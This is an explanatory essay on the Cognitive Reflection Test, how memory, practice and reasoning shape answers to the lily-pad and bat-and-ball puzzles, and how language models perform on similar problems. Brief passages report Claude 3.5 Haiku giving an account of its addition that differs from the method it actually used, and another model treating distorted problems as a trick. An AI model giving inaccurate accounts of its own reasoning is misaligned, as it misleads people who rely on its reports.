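The case for reflection rests largely on scores from the whole test, which predict how well people do on many other reasoning problems, even after researchers account for intelligence. But the three questions don't appear to measure a single trait. In the study by Stupple and colleagues, answers to them were too weakly related to meet the usual standard for a test (a reliability of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Evidence that reflection matters for the bat-and-ball problem therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the lily-pad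 puzzle.

Numeracy is the obvious alternative, since all three problems are mathematical. Sobkow, a psychologist who has studied the test in Poland, notes that the test overlaps substantially with both numeracy and intelligence. *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths* introduced the verbal test that Byrd and colleagues used, and reports that the verbal test is less related to numeracy than Frederick's is. That suggests the original partly measures skill with numbers. But calculation can't be the main difficulty in the lily-pad puzzle, because the only arithmetic it requires is subtracting 1 from 48. People also need to know that undoing a doubling means going back one period, and to see that this applies to the puzzle.

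People could gain that knowledge through practice and experience it as intuition. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* is an essay by someone who sees the answer to the lily pads at once and finds 24 completely unappealing, but still has to struggle with the bat and ball. The essay's explanation is that a mathematical education trains people's intuitions about exponential growth but teaches simultaneous equations as a set of formal rules. This is one person's experience, but it fits the finding that right answers to the lily pads were no slower than lured ones.

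Burič and Konrádová tested a similar idea from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. In this account, people who lack the relevant knowledge will not notice anything wrong with the lure, those who have it may notice and correct the error, and those who have practised it until it is automatic will think of the right answer first. To measure this knowledge, Burič and Konrádová gave participants the bare arithmetic behind the puzzles, such as 100 + 2x = 160. People who solved more of these sums, and solved them faster, gave more right answers to the puzzles even under pressure. Performance on the sums explained only about 10 per cent of the differences between people's first answers.

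They could not find an arithmetic problem to match the last of Frederick's questions, the lily-pad puzzle, so they left it out. The puzzle is easy to write as an equation, such as 2^(T − 48) = 1/2, where T is the day the lily pads cover half the lake. But hardly anyone solves it that way, and a person who could solve the equation might still answer 24.

Stanovich's account has the advantage of allowing for both reflection and practised intuition, in different people or in the same person at different times. A student may have to stop and correct 24 when first meeting the puzzle, but see 47 immediately some years later. For the lily-pad puzzle, the response times and the results from the Australian university favour knowledge and practice over a general tendency to reflect. A two-response study that reported results for this puzzle separately would be a better test.

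### Why speed cannot settle it

If such a study found many people answering 47 within seven seconds, it would show that they had not needed long deliberation. But it would not show whether they reasoned that a patch which doubles overnight was half as large the day before, recalled the rule that the halfway point comes one doubling before the end, or remembered the number 47, because each of these takes a second or two.

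The deadline is also less strict than it sounds. Burič and Konrádová based it on the average time ten people took to read the problems without solving them, which was 6.7 seconds. But reading times varied, with a standard deviation of 2.6 seconds, so a fairly fast reader would have had almost three seconds left, which is plenty of time to halve a number once but too little for most algebra. People can also start thinking before they finish reading.

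Purcell (2025) models two-response tests as a race in which evidence for each possible answer builds up separately and the first to reach a threshold wins. In such a model, a quick right answer means that the evidence for it built up fast, but we can't tell from the speed whether that evidence came from a memory or an inference.

Slow answers are no easier to interpret. A person may take half a minute because they are working the problem out, trying to remember where they have seen it, or checking an answer they remember.

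Answer speed is more informative when the reasoning is long, as it is for the full chessboard. A longer version of the lily-pad puzzle, asking when the patch first covers about a thousandth of the lake, might help in the same way. The answer is day 38, ten halvings back from full coverage on day 48, and few people could count back that far before the deadline. Someone who remembered that ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand could still find the answer in one step.

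## Prior exposure, practice and puzzles with changed numbers

Anyone who answers 47 to the lily pad problem within seconds may have seen it before. It is one of the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have appeared in bestselling books, newspapers and psychology courses, and which researchers have given to the same online volunteers many times. Changing the numbers is the obvious way to find out who is relying on memory.

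### How many people know the puzzles

For *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips (2016) tested 2,272 German-speaking volunteers whom research assistants had recruited through friends and relatives. Among those with complete answers, 44.9 per cent had done these or similar tasks before. Those who had averaged 1.65 right answers out of three, against 1.21 for the rest, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. Their odds of solving the lily-pad puzzle were about twice as high.

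The people who knew such puzzles were also eight years younger on average and better educated, so they might have done better anyway. But the gap appeared at every level of education. University graduates who knew such puzzles averaged 1.99, and other graduates 1.55. Among people whose highest qualification was an apprenticeship, the averages were 1.50 and 1.06. The 1.50 is slightly more than Harvard students scored in Frederick's original study.

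*Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) reports a wider gap among 142 volunteers recruited through social media and research websites. The 51 per cent who remembered at least one question averaged 2.36, and the others averaged 1.48. Of those who had seen the lily pad puzzle before, 86.5 per cent got it right, compared with 63.3 per cent of those who had not. About a third had met the questions in earlier research, nearly as many in books, websites or social media, and 22 per cent at school or university.

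Exposure is heaviest on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, many of them psychology experiments. It also extends to other well-known experiments. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (2016) cites a survey of 300 workers there, more than half of whom had already encountered the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, which test cooperation and bargaining.

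Asking people whether they have seen the questions before partly sorts them by how good they are at the puzzles, so the gap between 2.36 and 1.48 may not all be an effect of exposure. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test up to 25 times. Returning workers who remembered all three questions averaged 1.97, while those who said they had never seen them, although they had answered all three before, averaged 1.10.

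When Meyer and colleagues followed the same people from one test to the next, the average score rose by only 0.024 of a question each time. A comparison based on what people said they remembered would have suggested a rise of 0.829. Among the 329 workers who took the test at least seven times in one series of surveys, the share who solved the lily-pad problem rose from 62 per cent on the first test to 68 per cent on the seventh, while the time they spent on all three questions fell from 27 seconds to 11.

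Most of these regulars had probably met the test before the tracking began, and the first repeat may help more than later ones. Among 206 workers who were probably new to the test and took it twice, the average score rose from 1.17 to 1.28. Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018) found a gain of 0.14 of a question per test in *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*. The tests in that study were often many months apart, which gave people more time to come across the questions elsewhere.

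### What different numbers can reveal

A changed-number version keeps the structure of a puzzle but has a different right answer. Like tripling the grains on the chessboard, it detects people who have memorised only the answer, but not those who remember the method. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) uses a version in which the lily pads take 40 days to cover the lake, and people must work out how long they took to cover a quarter of it. The patch doubles every day, so it covered half the lake on day 39 and a quarter on day 38.

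| What the person relies on | Half of the lake, full on day 48 | A quarter of the lake, full on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the right answer | 47 | 47 |
| Memory of the lure | 24 | 24 |
| Taking the same fraction of the days | 24 | 10 |
| The rule "the day before the lake is full" | 47 | 39 |
| Going back one day for every halving | 47 | 38 |

Three of these routes lead to 47 on the original puzzle, but each leads to a different number on the changed one. Anyone who answers 47 to the changed puzzle isn't thinking about the lily pads, because that answer would mean the patch covered a quarter of the lake a week after covering all of it.

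The bottom row still includes both people who learned from a video to go back one day for every halving and people who worked that out on the spot. Changing the growth factor would separate some of them. If the patch triples every day and fills the lake on day 40, it covers a ninth of the lake on day 38. Someone who still goes back one day for every halving needs a little over three halvings to reach a ninth, so they would answer just before day 37. But a person could also have learned the general rule for any growth factor, so a right answer to a new variation only rules out that they relied on a narrower memorized rule.

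Mistakes on a changed puzzle are ambiguous too. Woike's lily-pad question takes two steps where the original takes one, so someone who reasoned correctly about the original might fail it because it is harder or because they overlooked the word "quarter". Meyer and colleagues changed only the number of days, so that the lake was full on day 46 and people still had to say when it was half full. About 52 per cent of workers who had not taken part in the previous series of surveys got it right. Among workers who took the original test once, 56 per cent had solved the original puzzle, so the change made little difference.

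### Old answers to altered questions

In 2016 Woike gave each of 1,966 Mechanical Turk workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball question. One was the original, and another asked for the price of the bat instead of the ball. The third removed the difficulty by saying that the bat costs $1.00 and that it costs more than the ball, which makes 10 cents the right answer. The last had a golden bat and a golden ball that cost $5,000 together, with the bat costing $4,000 more than the ball.

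| Question | Right answer | Gave it | Gave the new lure | Gave an answer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 cents | 43.5% | 53.2% (10 cents) | |
| Price of the bat | $1.05 | 20.7% | 18.0% ($1.00) | 56.8% (5 or 10 cents) |
| Bat simply costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 83.5% | none | 13.3% (5 cents) |
| Golden bat and ball | $500 | 36.6% | 57.8% ($1,000) | |

More than half of the people who were asked for the price of the bat gave a price for the ball instead. Some may have read carelessly, since a question about the ball is more natural to expect. But they answered much faster than the people who gave a price for the bat, which suggests that many already had the number in mind.

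The 13.3 per cent who said 5 cents to the easy question are better evidence of memory. Hardly anyone gets such a question wrong when it is new to them, and in an earlier study 98 per cent of people solved a similar one about a magazine and a banana. Those who said 5 cents answered quickly and had done far more tasks on the site than those who answered correctly. Experience helped people with the hard question but made them more likely to get the easy one wrong. Three workers noticed the difference but wrote to tell Woike that the question must contain a mistake.

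The golden bat and ball problem gives a rough estimate of how many right answers to the original come from memorised numbers. Woike assigned the versions at random, and the share of people who solved the golden version was 6.9 percentage points lower. If the two versions are equally hard, about a sixth of the right answers to the original came from people who knew only the answer. The rest came from people who could solve it with new numbers, whether they had learned the method or worked it out.

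Woike's second study, in 2018, gave 700 workers the three original questions and then changed versions of them. They averaged 1.93 correct answers on the originals and 1.60 on the changed versions. Most of the difference came from the lily pads, where 189 people got only the original right and 6 got only the changed version right. The corresponding counts were 69 and 11 for the bat and ball, and 11 and 22 for the widgets, where changing the numbers did not lower scores.

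The lily-pad question was the only one in which Woike changed what people had to find, from a half to a quarter. That makes memorised numbers an unlikely explanation for most of the 189 failures. Nearly a third of all participants gave either the right answer or the lure for the original question. Answers of 47 and 24 would mean people were repeating numbers, whereas 39 and 20 would mean they had noticed the 40 days but missed the quarter. Those who said 39 would still have understood doubling. Everyone had answered the original earlier in the same survey, so anyone who repeated numbers may have remembered them from minutes before.

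Scores on the two sets of questions were closely related, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). Scores on the changed questions correlated slightly better with people's ratings of their own skill with numbers (0.30 against 0.24) and with a test of financial knowledge (0.38 against 0.34), though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. They correlated less with how many tasks people had done on the site (0.17 against 0.25). All of this would be expected if a few people had memorised answers, but the changed test may also have correlated better with the other measures because it was harder and so separated the best participants from one another.

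In 2019, Woike surveyed 1,011 workers for the third study. About two thirds remembered seeing the bat-and-ball problem before, nearly always on Mechanical Turk.

| What they said they had memorised | Share of those who had seen it | Said 5 cents | Said 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 27.5% | 63.0% | 32.6% |
| The way to calculate it | 62.7% | 56.6% | 41.3% |
| Neither | 9.8% | 28.1% | 60.9% |

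A third of the people who had memorised an answer had memorised the wrong one, and four in ten of those who remembered a method were presumably just subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. These mistakes are understandable, since only 5 per cent had ever received feedback. Of those who had, 86 per cent got the question right.

The same workers also tried puzzles that were new to the site. In one, four even cuts divide a baguette into pieces 18 centimetres long, and the question is how long the pieces would be with eight cuts. Four cuts make five pieces, so the baguette is 90 centimetres long, and eight cuts make nine pieces of 10 centimetres. Far more people gave the lure, 9 centimetres, which comes from halving 18, so they had not learned from years of trick questions to distrust an easy answer.

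### Whether experience helps with new numbers

Researchers disagree about how much people learn from seeing the original questions. Haigh cites a study by Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci in which workers who had taken part in more experiments did much better on the original test but no better on a reworded one, which suggests they had learned the answers. Similarly, people who solved the golden bat and ball problem had not done significantly more tasks than those who didn't.

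Meyer and colleagues found the opposite. Workers who had taken the original test a few months earlier did better on the changed one. The lily-pad puzzle now used 46 days, which made the answer 45, so remembering the original answer of 47 would not have helped. Even so, 63 per cent of these workers got it right, against 52 per cent of newcomers. People who take part often tend to be better at these puzzles, so that comparison proves little. But among 1,028 people who had taken the original at least twice, those whose scores had risen also did better on the changed test than their first scores would predict.

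They may have learned only that the lake is half covered the day before it is fully covered, which is enough to solve both versions. Woike's question about a quarter of the lake would have identified anyone who knew only that rule, but Meyer and colleagues did not use it.

### How memorised answers can still predict

Haigh argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test may no longer be valid for people who know it, meaning that their scores may not measure what researchers use the test to measure. Researchers use it to see who questions a tempting answer, but a person who remembers the trick can answer correctly without doing so.

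Researchers usually check whether scores still predict other measures, and so far they do. Woike describes an analysis of six studies, with about 2,500 people in all, in which scores correlated as closely with other measures among people who had seen the questions as among those who had not. Meyer and colleagues asked 1,407 repeat participants for their results on the SAT, the American college entrance test. First scores on the reflection test correlated 0.38 with these results, and last scores 0.36.

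Stagnaro and colleagues studied 3,302 people who had taken the test at least twice, with a median of 221 days between the first and last occasions. Their first and last scores had a correlation of 0.81, and 64 per cent of people got the same score both times. Higher scorers were a little less likely to believe in God, with a correlation of about −0.21 when score and belief were measured on the same occasion and −0.20 when they were measured on different occasions.

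The lily pad puzzle can predict as well as before even if people don't think afresh each time. Suppose 55 of 100 people answer 47 and 45 answer 24, and a year later they all remember their answers and repeat them. Nobody has thought about doubling the second time, but the puzzle divides people exactly as it did before and predicts whatever it predicted then. The real figures are close to this. In Meyer and colleagues' data, 97 per cent of people who had solved the puzzle solved it again next time, and 86 per cent of those who had said 24 repeated it. People who reason the same way every time would produce these figures too, so we can't tell from a score that still predicts whether a particular person worked out 47 or remembered it.

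Some people do improve, and their gains could still spoil the test. Meyer and colleagues split the current score into parts:

current score = first score + gain from further reflection + everything else

Scores remain valid if the gain comes from the same trait as the first score and other factors contribute little. Some evidence suggests this is the case. Among people who got the lily pad question wrong at first, 8 per cent of those who had also missed the other two questions got it right the next time, compared with 23 per cent of those who had solved both. Also, only people who kept spending time on the questions improved.

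Their figures for the people who improved most are less reassuring. The 11 people who went from no right answers to three reported an average SAT score of 1147, which is closer to the 1104 average of people who scored zero both times than to the 1302 average of people who scored three both times. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, and those who rose to three from one or two had SAT scores much more like those of the top scorers.

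Meyer and colleagues also argue that looking up an answer can show reflection. A person who doubts their answer, looks up the solution, sits through a video and remembers the explanation has shown curiosity and patience. This is a fair point about people who search, but it is weaker for a student who heard the answer in a lecture. In Woike's third study, nobody who was new to the bat-and-ball problem admitted to searching for the solution.

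Learning can also make a test too easy to be useful. In Woike's second study, many of the most experienced workers got all three original questions right, so the test no longer distinguished between them. A version with different numbers distinguished between them better.

A safer defence of the test uses questions that people cannot have memorised. For *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), researchers who disagreed about whether the test measures anything besides mathematics worked together to give 4,407 people eight newly worded questions and eight ordinary maths problems. One of the new questions was a version of the lily-pad puzzle: if a baby bird doubles in weight every day and weighs a pound on day 12, when did it weigh half a pound? Fifty-five per cent of people gave the right answer, day 11, and 29 per cent gave the lure, day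 6.

The maths problems better predicted arithmetic skill, while the reflection questions better predicted beliefs, attitudes to risk and delay, and answers to trick questions without maths. So the test's predictive power does not depend on remembered numbers, though some of these people may have known the method. When participants learned which answers were wrong and tried again, their average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. They corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes, so for most of them failing to check was not the only problem.

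### Fifty bats and balls in an hour

Online workers see the same few questions at long intervals. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) tested more concentrated exposure by giving 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in about an hour, each with different objects and quantities. In one version, a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats. The correct answer is 20 cats, and the tempting wrong answer is 40. Participants gave a first answer within five seconds and then a considered one, and received no feedback.

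Thirty-eight people were wrong almost throughout, 14 were right from the start and 10 improved, so practice alone, with no sign that anything was wrong, left most people where they had begun. Boredom is not a good explanation for the 38, because the session also included 50 easy versions without the words "more than", and 97 per cent of first answers to these were right.

The ten who improved did so suddenly, within the first twenty problems. Typically, they gave a wrong quick answer, corrected it on reflection, and were right from the next problem onwards, even under time pressure. Most of the 14 who were right from the start had also needed to correct themselves once or twice. So a method can feel like intuition a minute after someone works it out.

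It is less clear what these people had learned. They may have understood why the difference has to be subtracted before the rest is split equally, or they may have noticed that the answer is always half of the tempting one. Halving the tempting answer still takes some insight, since a person has to see that this works for problems about dogs and cats as well as prices, but not for the easy versions.

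### What a short explanation teaches

Teaching worked much better than repetition. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) wrote a few sentences of explanation. They gave the right answer, said that many people think it is 10 cents, and showed why that cannot be right, without mentioning algebra or halving. In a trial with 104 people, 21 per cent solved the original problem, and 68 per cent solved a similar one after reading the explanation.

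Boissin and colleagues then used the two-response test to find out whether training made people better at correcting a wrong first answer or stopped them from producing it. In the larger of two experiments, a randomly chosen group tried three problems and read an explanation after each, while a control group tried the same problems without explanations. The share of correct first answers, given within eight seconds, rose from 8 to 54 per cent in the trained group and by only 6 percentage points in the control group. After training, most people whose final answer was right had also answered correctly the first time. About a third of the trained group stayed wrong throughout.

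To see whether people had merely learned to halve the tempting number, Boissin and colleagues added another ball:

A bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. What does one ball cost?

The tempting answer is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30. If one ball costs x dollars, the two balls cost 2x and the bat costs 2 + 2x, so

2x + (2 + 2x) = 2.60

and x is 0.15, or 15 cents. On these problems, the trained group's considered answers improved by 27 percentage points and the control group's by 8. Some people had therefore learned more than a halving trick. But the trained group had gained 47 points on the ordinary problems, so for many of them the lesson did not stretch to a second ball. Written explanations point the same way. Of 32 trained people who got the last ordinary problem right, 22 could justify their answer correctly.

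The training did not help people with other kinds of puzzle. Trained people did no better than the control group on versions of the widget question or the question about overtaking the runner in second place, even though a general habit of distrusting easy answers would have helped with both. They also did no better on simple arithmetic problems. Short explanations have since helped people with puzzles in which a stereotype suggests a tempting wrong answer, but again not with other kinds of puzzle.

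A similar lesson on the lily pad puzzle would probably help people with the baby bird puzzle, and perhaps with the version that asks about a quarter of a lake. It would be much more surprising if the lesson improved their forecasts of the pollution index.

Two months later, 34 of the trained people came back and tried new versions of the problem before any further teaching. Their considered answers were right 52 per cent of the time, down from 66 per cent just after the training but far above the 12 per cent before it. Their first answers were right 40 per cent of the time. Every problem had new quantities, so they could not have been repeating a number and must have remembered a way of solving the problem.

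## Language models given the same kinds of question

Nobody knows what else Boissin's trained participants read or heard about such puzzles in the two months before they came back. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, allow a closer check. The makers of some models publish the training text, so anyone can search it for a puzzle and its answer. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model and ask it the same question a thousand times, each time with no record of the earlier attempts.

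Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the text their models learn from, and even if they did, a search for "lily pads" would miss the same puzzle about algae. Psychologists have therefore mostly written new versions of the puzzles, as they do when testing people.

### Fifty new doubling puzzles

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They prepared 50 new versions of each of Frederick's three questions. In one doubling puzzle, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, and the tempting wrong answer is day 30. They gave all 150 puzzles to ten OpenAI models and one puzzle of each kind to 455 people, not counting another 45 whom they excluded for admitting they had used a language model or other help. The separate figures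 for doubling come from the preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022).

| | All puzzles: right | All puzzles: lure | Doubling: right | Doubling: lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 12% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 56% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The oldest and smallest models mostly gave neither the right answer nor the lure. Two of them got 15 per cent right, nearly all on the widget puzzles, where the answer is the number that appears most often in the question. These models tended to repeat that number in any puzzle, so their right answers probably came from neither reasoning nor memory of the puzzle.

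GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer to the doubling puzzles twice as often as people did. Its answer to the puzzle about bats, "30 days", probably did not come from its training text, because the puzzle was new. The model had presumably learned to halve the number of days.

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working before answering. To see whether this helped, Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. ChatGPT-4's overall score fell by 7 percentage points, to 88 per cent, and it gave the lure 10 per cent of the time. But it still solved every doubling puzzle, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 88 per cent of them, up from 56. When the researchers told an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, to work through the puzzles with algebra, its score rose from 0 to 42 per cent on the bat-and-ball puzzles but only from 12 to 16 per cent on the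 doubling ones. The doubling puzzle seems to need less working than the bat and ball for models too, as British students' response times had suggested for people.

A model can't solve these new puzzles by remembering the answer 47, but they all ask when something is half full or half finished, so it can solve them by subtracting one from the total time. GPT-3-davinci-003 learned this shortcut after the researchers put seven solved doubling puzzles before the question, and its score rose from 12 to 92 per cent. ChatGPT-4 may have used only this shortcut too, and a question about a quarter of the cave, like Woike's about the lake, would have helped to find out. For the bats, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out a more general method, setting 2^n equal to half of 2^60 and taking logarithms, which would also work for a quarter.

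### The puzzles since 2025

Models have improved a great deal since then. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, gave the same 150 puzzles to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options without writing out any working. It got 99 per cent right. The puzzles had been public for years by then and may have been in Jev's training text. But Jev also got 96 per cent right on control versions in which the tempting answer is correct, so it had not simply learned to avoid tempting answers. Having options to choose from also helped, because checking whether 5 cents fits the bat-and-ball question is easier than working out the answer.

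Jev did much worse when it had to work out something the question didn't state. In simple two-player games where the most obvious move was wrong, it chose the best move only 33 per cent of the time, but 98 per cent of the time when the researchers told it what its opponent would do. When they asked it separately to predict the opponent's move, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Like the squash players who knew about sample size, Jev had the knowledge it needed but did not use it in the decision.

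A recent model may give a wrong answer to a question it can solve. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, told models to play people with different levels of cognitive reflection and gave them two other reflection tests. One question asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The lure is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right even when playing someone unreflective. Three other models gave lured answers, and on one of the tests Claude Sonnet 5 gave them about as often as people do. The instructions invited such answers, so giving them doesn't show that a model couldn't solve the questions. Even so, between 49 and 85 per cent of the characters these three models played got full marks, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of people.

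Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used models whose makers have released all the training text and many copies saved during training. They wrote 200 variants of each reflection puzzle and checked whether each copy gave more probability to the right answer or the lure. On the lily pad puzzle, the smaller model gave more probability to the lure through most of its training. The larger one switched between the two answers, even late in training.

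In another test, the earlier answers in a list of sums happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of writing 4. The larger model scored 81 per cent at one point in training, 0 per cent a little later and about 82 per cent soon after that, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited space in the model, and that the latest stretch of training text may determine which prevails. This is a hypothesis, but the swings show that a model can fail a puzzle without permanently losing the method. Testing a copy saved at only one point in training is therefore a risky way to judge what a model has learned.

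### Changed numbers in school mathematics

Researchers have also changed the numbers in school mathematics problems on a much larger scale. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test for language models, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b, a small model, fell from 87 to 79 per cent, but GPT-4o stayed at 95 per cent and o1-mini's score rose slightly.

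The models did far worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Even the accuracy of o1-preview, the best model on these problems, fell from about 93 per cent to 77. The researchers suspected that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training text.

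The evidence from the changed numbers is weaker than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in about half of those eight. Woike's question about a quarter of the lake had a similar weakness. For two models, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that they were repeating patterns from their training. All 20 models were small and are now out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

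Distraction has also become less of a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, and only GPT-4o-mini did very badly when the problems included distracting material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of harder problems, from a mathematics competition, in 13 ways. All the models did fairly well when the wording changed, but some smaller models scored zero when the text was distorted. Averaged over all the changes, accuracy fell by 53 per cent for one small model and by 52 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus, a much stronger one. The paper attributes Claude's drop to its having treated the garbled text as an attempt to trick it. If so, its low score had little to do with memory or mathematics.

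### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's answers alone rarely reveal its method, but researchers can look for that method inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6", and worked out which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

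The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which add to a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

This is a mixture of memory and procedure. The model had memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5, much as a child does, but it did not need to store 36 + 59 = 95. There are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another and only 100 ways to pair their last digits, so a small table and a rough estimate can replace a very large table. The model also used the stored fact when the text contained no sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from its number, which requires the same addition.

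When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. It had presumably learned to add from examples of sums and to explain addition from people's explanations. The tracing method gives only an approximate picture of what happens inside a model, and the example covers one narrow kind of problem in one model from 2024. Still, it shows that a model can give a right answer and describe a valid way to reach it without having used that way itself.

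### Copied biases and an original proof

Models also learn from text about people's mistakes. Any training set with much psychology in it will include reports that people answer 24 to the lily pad question. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether exposure to text about a bias makes a model show it. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone with this bias might refuse a coin toss that pays $6 for a win and takes $5 for a loss.

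Before reading any research summary, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times as much weight as gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after it read the summary of a paper that put the ratio for people at 1.96, and was 1.04 after a paper that put it at 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested Qwen 2.5, which shifted in the same direction but much less. They conclude that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy for language models.

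But the researchers had instructed the models to answer using only the information in the summary, so GPT-4o may just have been following that instruction. Another of their experiments is more persuasive. The models read about an invented study in which people had either avoided or sought risky bets, and then faced similar choices themselves. The models followed a study of 43 people as closely as one of 10,583, although the smaller study is much weaker evidence.

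In all these experiments, the models read about the bias just before answering, which differs from having encountered it in training. None of the experiments involved growth. Articles about the lily-pad problem usually explain that 24 is wrong and 47 is right, so a model that copied from one could give either answer.

Copying people also doesn't explain many of the mistakes that models make. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models of the time a set of classic reasoning problems, many of them from Kahneman and Tversky. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 22 per cent of its answers and other mistakes in about 44 per cent. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that copying human language explains little about the range of biases in models.

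Copying an existing answer cannot explain a proof that nobody had written. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a square grid gives many such pairs. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance one. Four of them are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of five steps because 3² + 4² = 5². Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has about six pairs per point. Other spacings give more pairs per point, but the number rises very slowly as the grid grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, or more precisely that for any fixed ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once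 n is large enough.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model may well have used methods learned from published mathematics, as human mathematicians do. But the conjecture had been open for 80 years, so the model could not have found the answer in its training text, and it would have repeated the conjecture if it had only repeated what mathematicians had written.

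This model was much stronger than the two that Yechiam and Tarabeih tested, so the two results don't conflict. Even a single model could copy a bias in one task and find a new proof in another. The proof doesn't show how any model would answer the lily-pad puzzle, which a model could solve from memory.

### What carries over to people

ChatGPT-4 solved all 50 new doubling puzzles without writing out any steps, which is evidence against the view that such puzzles can only be solved by deliberate, explicit steps. People may still need those steps. A model has usually read far more puzzles and solutions than any person, so its performance doesn't show what a student can do on first seeing the lily pad puzzle. A model's response time depends largely on its hardware and the length of its answer, so it can't be compared with the seven seconds in a two-response test.

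The addition study suggests caution about people's explanations. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud, or to justify an answer afterwards, assume that the explanation at least partly reflects how the person reached the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows that an explanation can be fluent and correct without coming from the process that produced the answer. The study doesn't show that this happens in people. A person who says they carried the 1 may have learned to add that way at school and still do it, and someone who thinks aloud is describing work still under way, whereas Claude gave its explanation after it had answered.

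The studies of models provide the least evidence about exponential growth bias. Hagendorff's puzzles require undoing one doubling, and the school problems mostly require ordinary arithmetic. A model that continued 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 correctly would probably calculate the answer, which Wagenaar and Sagaria had asked their subjects not to do. A model that guessed far too low might have learned to do so from people's guesses, in which case its answer would not be independent evidence of why people guess low.

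## Arguments about whether reasoning is only retrieval

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using only what it had learned in training, so one could argue that the whole answer came from memory. One could argue the same about a person who works out the number of grains on the chessboard, since that person once learned to double and multiply. If the argument is right, asking whether an answer shows reasoning or memory makes little sense.

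### The reducing argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every right answer about compounding, apart from lucky guesses, uses something the person has learned.
2. Using something learned is retrieval.
3. So every such answer is retrieval, including the ones people call reasoned.

Right answers almost certainly use learning, since even a child who discovers the pattern in the chessboard totals without help has to know how to count. The claim that using something learned is retrieval is much less convincing.

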